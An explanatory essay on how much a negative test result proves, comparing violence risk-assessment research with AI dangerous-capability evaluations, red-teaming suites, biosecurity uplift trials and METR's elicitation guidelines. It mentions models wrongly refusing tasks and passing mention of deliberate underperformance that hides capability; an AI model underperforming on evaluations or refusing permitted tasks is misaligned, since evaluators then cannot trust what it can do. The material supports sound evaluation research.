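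Even the MacArthur count is probably too low. The researchers could not count any violence patients might have committed during weeks in jail or back in hospital. Among eligible patients with schizophrenia, 43.7% refused to take part, and the critics argue that people who refuse such interviews are more violent than average. The researchers reply that other biases in the sample had the opposite effect and that nobody knows the net effect.

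Most of the additional violence found in these studies is less serious. About half of the MacArthur incidents consisted of kicking, biting, choking, hitting or beating, and few caused severe injury, though three of the 951 patients killed six people between them. Official records are a far more reliable guide to killings than to assaults.

### When the follow-up is weak

Follow-up studies can undercount an assessment's misses because some violence goes unreported. If a cleared patient hits a relative and nobody tells the police or the hospital, a study based on records will count the clearance as correct.

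The figures from Lidz and colleagues show how large the effect could be. Their percentages imply that about 129 of the 357 comparison patients and about 189 of the 357 flagged patients were violent. The first column of the table gives these results. The other two columns are hypothetical and show what the researchers would have found if they had used records that showed only some of the violent patients.

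| | Three sources | Records show a quarter of violent patients in both groups | Records show half of violent patients in the flagged group and a quarter in the cleared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known violent, of 357 cleared | 129 | 32 | 32 |
| Known violent, of 357 flagged | 189 | 47 | 95 |
| Apparent negative predictive value | 64% | 91% | 91% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 59% | 59% | 75% |

With the poorer records, the clinicians' clearances appear to be right 91% of the time instead of 64%, although the patients and predictions are the same. Sensitivity doesn't change as long as the records miss the same share of violent people among flagged and cleared patients. That assumption is optimistic, because staff may well watch flagged patients more closely after discharge and so learn of more of their violence. Sensitivity then looks too high as well, as the last column shows.

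Close supervision can also distort the figures in the other direction. If it prevents flagged patients from being violent, correct warnings look like false alarms, and the tool appears to predict a smaller share of violence than it would have without the supervision.

An AI developer who clears a model, releases it and hears of no serious misuse is in much the same position as a researcher who has only arrest records. The lack of reports is some evidence that the evaluation was right if nobody could overlook the harm. It is much weaker evidence for harms such as a quiet intrusion into a company's network, where the victim may never learn that a model helped.

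### Why reviewers trusted "low risk"

The widely repeated claim that these tools identify low-risk people accurately comes from *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012). The review pooled 73 samples from 13 countries, with about 24,800 people, of whom 23.7% offended over an average of about four years. It covered nine common tools and excluded the studies in which actuarial scales were first calibrated, because those tend to overstate a tool's accuracy. Published papers often lacked the basic counts, so the reviewers asked the original researchers for them and obtained new figures for 60% of the people.

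For the tools designed to predict violence, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% |
| Specificity | 36% |
| Median positive predictive value | 41% |
| Median negative predictive value | 91% |
| Median base rate of violence | 32% |

The reviewers used the negative predictive value (NPV) to calculate the "number safely discharged", which is how many people rated low-risk a hospital could release before one of them was violent. The formula is 1/(1 − NPV) − 1, so an NPV of 91% gives about 10. If a hospital detained everyone the tools flagged, most of those people would not have been violent. Fazel and colleagues therefore thought the tools were better for screening out low-risk people than for justifying detention. They also warned that the tools could only sort people roughly into groups, and could not safely determine an individual's prognosis.

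The 91% is more impressive than the 99.7% in the Swedish study of schizophrenia, because violence was common in these samples and clearing everyone would have been right only about 68% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a "low risk" rating is 0.08 / 0.36, or about 0.22, so the rating cut the odds of violence to less than a quarter of what they had been. A rating of moderate or high risk multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. At this cut-off, the low-risk rating was therefore the more informative of the two, whatever the base rate.

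That result depends on the cut-off, however. Most of the tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and the reviewers counted everyone rated moderate or high as flagged. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 32%, the pooled figures imply that the tools would flag about 730 and clear about 270, of whom about 26 would be violent. The tools missed few violent people because they cleared few people. When the reviewers counted moderate-risk people as cleared instead, sensitivity fell and specificity rose considerably, so the 92% figure doesn't apply to a hospital that releases its moderate-risk patients.

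A developer who sets its alarm at 16 solved hacking tasks, when the threshold is 20, makes the same trade-off. It will stop more models that are harmless, but a model that stays below the alarm is more likely to be harmless.

### What newer reviews found

Henry Steadman, who had worked on the Baxstrom follow-ups, reviewed the field in 2000 in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*. He wrote that researchers had made great advances in how they thought about dangerousness, but that disappointingly little had helped front-line clinicians assess it. Later reviews suggest that progress has remained slow.

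*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers only people leaving forensic hospitals. It includes 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients in 12 countries. For the tools with enough independent tests to combine, the pooled AUC for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Mossman had estimated an average AUC of 0.67 for the unaided clinicians in four of the studies that Monahan reviewed. The comparison is rough, because the patients and outcomes differ and Mossman had to estimate each curve from a single point, but it shows no sign of a large improvement in four decades.

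Only nine of the 50 studies reported the figures that someone relying on a "low risk" rating would need. In those studies, sensitivity for violent reoffending ranged from 33% to 80%. The weakest tool missed two out of three people who went on to reoffend violently, and the best missed one in five. All of these sensitivities are below the 92% that Fazel and colleagues reported, probably largely because the newer review used each study's own cut-off and did not always count moderate risk as a warning.

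Specificity ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Even with the highest specificity, a "low risk" rating from the least sensitive tool would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.67 / 0.85, or about 0.8, and would hardly have changed the estimated chance of violence. The highest sensitivity and specificity together would have given a ratio of 0.24, close to the pooled figure in the older review.

Negative predictive value ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, but even a high value can mean little when few people reoffend. Only about 12% of patients discharged from forensic hospitals are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years. Rating everyone in such a group low-risk would give a value of 0.88, so a tool with a value of 0.90 could be close to useless.

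The studies also had weak follow-up. Ogonah and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 measured violence by new offences on official records, and only three used reports from patients or people who knew them. If records miss violence in this group as they did in other groups, the actual negative predictive values are lower than the published ones.

The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had analysed their data. Under the checklist that the reviewers used, a single failing is enough for that rating, and they concede that the checklist may be too strict for research on crime. But only one study had checked calibration, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a tool's stated percentages. That study tested FoVOx, a tool that Seena Fazel, the review's senior author, helped to develop.

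Their advice is more cautious than the 2012 review's. They say hospitals should not use these tools to decide how long someone stays unless tests have shown high sensitivity, which few published studies measure.

Machine learning has not yet solved the problem. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of 40 models, covering more than two million people. These were "black box" models such as neural networks, whose workings people cannot easily follow. Their AUCs ran from 0.68 to 0.99, well above those of the older tools. However, only three studies tested a model on data from elsewhere, and one of those found that its models transferred poorly. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases per variable, although guidelines recommend more than twenty. With so few cases, a model can memorise the quirks of its own sample,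 which probably explains some of the highest AUCs. Eight studies reported calibration, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias.

### When most of the violence comes from the low-risk group

In Kozol's study, only 8% of the people cleared turned out to be violent, yet they made up about two thirds of all those who did. When clinicians clear many more people than they flag, the cleared group can include more violent people even though its rate of violence is lower.

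Most violent people will come from the cleared group whenever

(number cleared / number flagged) > (rate among the flagged / rate among the cleared)

Kozol's clinicians cleared 7.9 people for every one they flagged (386 / 49), but the flagged people were violent only 4.4 times as often as the cleared people (35% / 8%), so most of the violent people were among those cleared. To flag most of them, the clinicians would have had to flag more people or better distinguish those who would be violent from those who wouldn't.

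Mossman invented an example to show how far the cut-off alone can shift the balance between missed violent patients and false alarms. In it, a tool with an AUC of 0.83, better than most real ones, scores 320 patients, of whom 80 will be violent. The hospital then chooses the score above which it treats a patient as dangerous.

| Cut-off score | Patients cleared | Violent among them | Rate among the cleared | Share of the 80 violent patients who were cleared |
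|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 47 | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Low | 96 | 4 | 4% | 5% |
| Middle | 200 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| High | 284 | 53 | 19% | 66% |

With the highest cut-off, the tool flags 36 patients, 27 of whom are violent, but it clears 53 of the 80 violent patients. With the lowest, a cleared patient poses about as little risk as a member of the public without a mental disorder, but the hospital clears only 47 people and learns little about the other 273. Mossman concludes that even a fairly accurate tool may not help much with decisions about individual patients, because many clinicians would still take precautions with someone who had a 10% chance of serious violence.

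Some real results are more encouraging. Mossman cites an early risk tool, built from the MacArthur data, that sorted 939 patients into three groups. Only 3.9% of the 462 low-risk patients were violent, compared with 43.6% of the 257 high-risk patients and 20.9% of the rest. The low-risk group included half of all the patients but only about 18 of the roughly 176 violent ones, or one in ten, even though the researchers had used all three sources to look for violence. However, the researchers had built the tool on these same patients, and Mossman thought its accuracy was almost certainly overstated.

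Critics of a tool tend to quote the share of violent people it cleared, while its defenders quote the share of cleared people who were not violent. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A doctor discharging one patient needs to know that patient's chance of being violent. A health service that wants less violence overall needs to know how much of it comes from people it has flagged, because supervising them more closely can't prevent violence by anyone else. With the highest cut-off in Mossman's example, even perfect supervision of everyone flagged would not stop two thirds of the violent patients.

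Developers and regulators of AI are in a similar position. A developer may reasonably release a model that, after a negative result, has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the industry clears 200 such models, a regulator should expect about two of them to be dangerous, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 87%. The errors may well be correlated, because developers often use similar tests. The expected number would still be two, but dangerous models would be more likely to come in clusters, because one shared blind spot could let several through.

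## How many failed attempts does it take to rule a capability out?

Researchers need years of follow-up to learn how often a violence assessment misses someone. AI testers can gather a different kind of evidence much faster by giving a model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task. If every attempt fails, that puts an upper limit on how often the model could succeed.

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so one outcome doesn't change the chance of the next. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the limit, the tester asks which success rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

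(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. At any higher success rate, n straight failures would be even less likely, so the tester can rule those rates out with 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

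| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that failed all ten of its runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on the next run. Similarly, if a forensic hospital discharged 30 patients it had rated low-risk, and none were convicted of violence within two years, the true conviction rate for such patients could still be 9.5%, which is not far below the 12% for all patients discharged from forensic hospitals.

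The 95% means that if the success rate were at or above the limit, the tester would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no successes. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on the prior.

### Starting from the assumption of danger

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. They observe that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely show with statistical rigour that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. Their one-sided test starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and the evaluator must collect enough failures to reject that assumption.

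Most experiments start by assuming there is no effect, so a small sample tends to produce the reassuring answer that the capability is absent. With Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, a small sample isn't enough to rule the capability out. Even if all 20 of an evaluator's attempts fail, the evaluator can't exclude a 1% success rate.

The test can also allow a few successes if it includes more attempts. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The extra attempts are often worthwhile because a model can be safe enough without having a success rate of zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of failing 299 times in a row, so about a quarter of such models would not pass. With 628 attempts and up to two successes allowed, about 97% would pass.

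Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. In their analysis, the method takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 0.1% rate, with no more than a 5% chance of either mistake. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 628. In a sequential test, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. The evaluator stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favour of either rate. A model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 390 attempts on average. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because anyone who can stop whenever the results look good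 will clear too many dangerous models.

If a developer runs ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous capability, the chance of at least one wrong clearance could be as high as 40%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to 528 per capability. The Simes correction, which the paper also adapts, is less strict because it ranks the results from strongest to weakest and holds the weaker ones to a looser standard.

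A cautious evaluator can follow this advice and still heed the warning in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. That warning concerns trials that start by assuming the model gives no harmful help, where a stricter standard makes it harder to raise the alarm. When the test starts by assuming danger, a stricter standard makes it harder to clear the model.

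Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit shows which success rates remain possible, but not how much more likely a clean result is from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. Bandana Kaur calculates this likelihood ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur mainly considers red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) with a fixed list of prompts that might draw out harmful answers.

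Kaur compares a risky model, which gives harmful answers at some rate p, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result from n prompts is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table gives its value for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench suite, along with the likelihood ratio for exactly one harmful answer. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the model is acceptable, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that it is risky.

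| Harmful answers from the risky model | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

As harmful answers become rarer, the likelihood ratio for a clean result approaches 1, because even the risky model would usually give no harmful answers in 520 tries. If a 0.01% rate is dangerous, a clean AdvBench result is almost no evidence against that danger.

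Kaur also calculates that, for 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate the clean result is stronger evidence, and at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as worthless.

The argument is right about common harms, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. If the risky model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it should give about five in 520, so a single one is also evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur acknowledges this reversal, which begins at about 0.27%. Above that rate, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, though the clean result is stronger. The comparison also applies only to claims about how often a model does something, since a single success refutes a claim that it can't do it at all.

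How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator then needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the worrying rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts don't halve the odds of danger.

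Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100, has too few to exclude a 0.1% rate. A model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench and a 12% chance of giving none on the largest suite. A developer comparing two models would need even more prompts, about 3,700 for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model had halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

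The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, uses safe prompts to check whether models refuse too often. The audit is therefore best read as showing what samples of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can support, and that conclusion seems secure.

### Better attempts instead of more attempts

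Using a longer list of prompts is an inefficient way to get better evidence. Kaur shows that a procedure that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide much stronger evidence with far fewer trials.

If an expert red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. This is stronger evidence than a "low risk" rating from the violence tools that Fazel and colleagues pooled (about 0.22). A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match the failed campaign if the dangerous model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one half as often.

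The strength of a failure as evidence also depends on how often the team succeeds against acceptable models. Suppose a second team also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but reports success against 85% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because it counts harmless textbook facts as dangerous answers. A failure by this team has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. Five independent failures by the second team would be slightly weaker evidence than one by the first.

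Evaluators also have to count each campaign as a single trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one campaign. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what the first expert learned. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting every prompt in such a campaign as a separate trial. The success rates in these examples are illustrative, and developers seldom publish the rates a real calculation would need.

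### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

The rule of three only works if attempts are independent, but testers often run the same tasks repeatedly. If a model fails a hacking task once because it doesn't know the relevant technique, it will probably fail the next nine times for the same reason. Those nine failures are weak evidence about whether it could solve a different task.

Survey statisticians handle this with a "design effect". If the tester runs each task m times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, then

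effective number of attempts = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and a correlation of 1 means that the model either always solves a given task or never does. The table gives the formula's results for 50 tasks with ten runs each, when every run fails.

| Correlation | Effective attempts | Upper limit by the rule of three |
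|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 failures count as about 91 independent ones. More runs on the same 50 tasks would barely help, because by this formula even an unlimited number would count as no more than 100 independent attempts. A tester who can run 500 attempts learns more about the model's general ability by using 500 different tasks.

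The formula is only an approximation when there are no successes. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. With the same correlation of 0.5, the limit under that model is about 2%, which is lower than 3.3% but more than three times the 0.6% from a naive count. The tester also has to estimate the correlation, and can't do so from 500 failures alone. They could, for example, use results from easier tasks or from a stronger AI model.

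The MacArthur researchers had the same problem with patients who were violent more than once. They reported both the share of patients who were violent and the number of acts, since several acts by one person are little evidence about anyone else. AI developers don't always make the unit so clear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many of those were harmful. The published figure supports an estimate of about 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%, but it doesn't give the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

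Failures can also be correlated across the whole test. If every attempt uses the same poor prompt, the model may fail all of them for that reason, and adding tasks won't reveal the problem.

The limit also doesn't carry over to tasks of a different kind. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is expected, because the suites imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so it is unknown how well the suites represent real attackers.

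### What a determined user can do with a small success rate

After 520 failures, a model could still have a success rate of 0.5%. That sounds negligible, but the user may be able to try again. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 = 99.3%

To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row. This standard requires about 58 test attempts for every attempt an attacker might make. A developer can't meet it by repetition alone if attackers have more computing power or time than the testers.

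Retrying only works if the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. In hacking, attackers often know immediately, because they either gain access or don't. In biology, finding the one correct protocol among 200 might take weeks of laboratory work, and 1,000 attempts would be infeasible.

Whether retrying helps also depends on how correlated the outcomes are across attempts at the same task. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that the model solves any task about once in 200 attempts, in which case retrying helps. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in 200 and never solves the others. Retrying a single target would then usually be useless, but an attacker who didn't care which target they hit could try different ones until an attempt succeeded.

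### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, far more than evaluators can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a given try. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so this probability is more informative than a single success or failure. Two prompts may both fail on the first try, though one would work once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

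The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these maximum probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Their method takes the ten highest probabilities from a small test, transforms them so that they lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line to the size of the deployment. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

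To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, all asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values.

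This is much better than the rule of three, which after a hundred failures gives only an upper limit of 3%, not a forecast. But it requires either the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words or a great many repeated samples. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which may differ from the probability of a useful answer. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and that attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. A skilled attacker would adapt, so the forecasts are more trustworthy for crowds of ordinary users than for the most dangerous individuals.

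The method also seems better suited to testing whether a model will reveal something it knows than whether it can complete a long task. A 32-step attack has no single sentence whose probability a tester could measure, though the number of steps completed can serve as a cruder measure of how close the model came to succeeding.

### When people are part of the test

Many of the feared harms involve a person using a model, so developers also want to know the model's "uplift", meaning how much it improves what people can do. The usual method is a randomised trial in which some participants get the model and the internet, and others get only the internet. A negative result in such a trial is a difference too small to be statistically significant, and people often misread it as proof that the model doesn't help.

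Early trials asked participants for written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation study, begun in the summer of 2023, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time). With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a huge effect. In a 2024 OpenAI study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

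*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which CSIS also cites, reports the largest trial of practical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

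Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology, who also overestimated the success rates. Hong and colleagues summarise their forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it. Given the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds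 of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Those figures give an approximate likelihood ratio for the finding of "no significant difference". If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still produce that finding 64% of the time, compared with at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. The ratio is about 0.64 / 0.95, or two thirds, so the finding is weak evidence against a doubling. For a tripling the ratio is about 0.28, so the finding is reasonably good evidence against it. The actual estimate of the effect was slightly below 1, which makes the evidence against large effects somewhat stronger than these ratios suggest.

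The result is more reassuring in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. This trial makes a gain of that size unlikely for beginners who have eight weeks and use 2025 models.

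Other measures in the trial suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the difference was significant among people who attended almost every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they chose it after seeing the results, but it uses far more data than nine successes. The most reasonable reading is that AI probably helped a little.

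*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing for such cases. Before the trial, researchers state the smallest effect that would worry them, and afterwards they try to show that the real effect is smaller. The paper uses a fivefold improvement as an example and recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the chosen effect. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it would count as evidence against a fivefold improvement but not against a twofold one. Researchers can't use statistics to decide whether a twofold improvement matters, because that depends on how many people might try.

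If 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, a trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. According to METR, its trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Easier tasks would produce more successes, so a trial would need fewer people, but the tasks would resemble the real danger less.

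Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. So this kind of trial measures both the model's ability and the user's skill with AI, and a null result may mean that the participants didn't know how to use the model well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about.

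*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models' mistakes partly explain the laboratory result, which many people had attributed to beginners' lack of hands-on skill, something text can't supply. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several fragments, and their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right fragments with the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who had a chance. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the remaining barrier for beginners may be lower than the trial suggested.

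Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, try to make such trials easier to interpret by specifying in advance how much training participants may have, which stages of an attack their plans must cover, and what counts as "material" uplift. One group plans without the model, a second plans without it and then revises with it, and a third uses it from the start. This separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. In their own study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological ones.

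Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material uplift only if it is both large and statistically significant, so a trial with too few participants will tend to find none, even if it exists. They failed to confirm material uplift for the other three kinds of attack, but showing that there was none would take an equivalence test with a limit set in advance.

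## How much ability can a weak test leave hidden?

Extra attempts help little if every attempt has the same handicap. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and feeds the results back to it. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. More runs with the original scaffold would only have measured the 5% more precisely.

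### Ordinary reasons for failing

A capable model can fail a test for several reasons besides poor tools, even when it isn't deliberately underperforming. The tester may set a token budget that runs out before the model has finished. A bug may cut off the end of the instructions. The model may refuse a task that sounds harmful, or wrongly insist that it can't use the internet. The task may be broken, with a missing file or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. A model that has had too little further training may also give up early, or stop to ask a question when no human is there to answer.

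These causes are easy to confuse. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the software test Terminal-Bench, reports that at the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2. Most of the gap closed when the models had more time, so Codex had mainly made them faster.

Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate always depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the tester has in mind and the sampling method, as well as on the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

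### Sorting the failures

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation. It wanted evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without having to make all the improvements themselves. Someone who steals a model can train it further, and the users of a popular model will try many approaches that the testers didn't. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

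1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools. Give it a command line, room to reason step by step and a way of keeping track of long tasks. If there are several versions of the model, use the one that performs best.
2. Practise on a development set, a group of tasks separate from the real test. Find out what causes the failures and fix it with further training or a better scaffold. Stop after removing every "spurious" failure and dealing with either all the major causes or the five biggest.
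3. Run the real test, find out why each failed run failed, and sort the failures by cause.
4. Look for red flags, such as failures on easy tasks, or very different scores on repeated runs of one task.
5. Put a reference model through the same procedure and check that its score is about what one would expect.
6. Write a report on the failures and red flags, and declare that no easy way of dramatically improving the score is known and that any safety margin is large enough.

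The final score depends heavily on how failures are sorted. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples include refusals, formatting errors and crashes. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps with one task might hurt with another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

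METR suggests recognising a spurious failure by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that training can probably remove, whereas one that errs in both directions may simply be bad at judging difficulty.

Evaluators must correct every spurious failure in the actual test by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure, or counting the run as a success. They leave real failures alone if they have already tried to fix that kind of failure on the development set. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

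Suppose the developer with forty hacking tasks reads the transcripts of the 28 that its model failed and judges nine of the failures to be spurious. It fixes what caused them and runs those nine tasks again, and the model solves six. The score rises from 12 to 18, which is above the alarm at 16 but below the threshold of 20. If the developer had saved time by counting all nine as successes, the score would have been 21 and the result positive. If it had counted all nine as real failures, the score would have stayed at 12, below the alarm.

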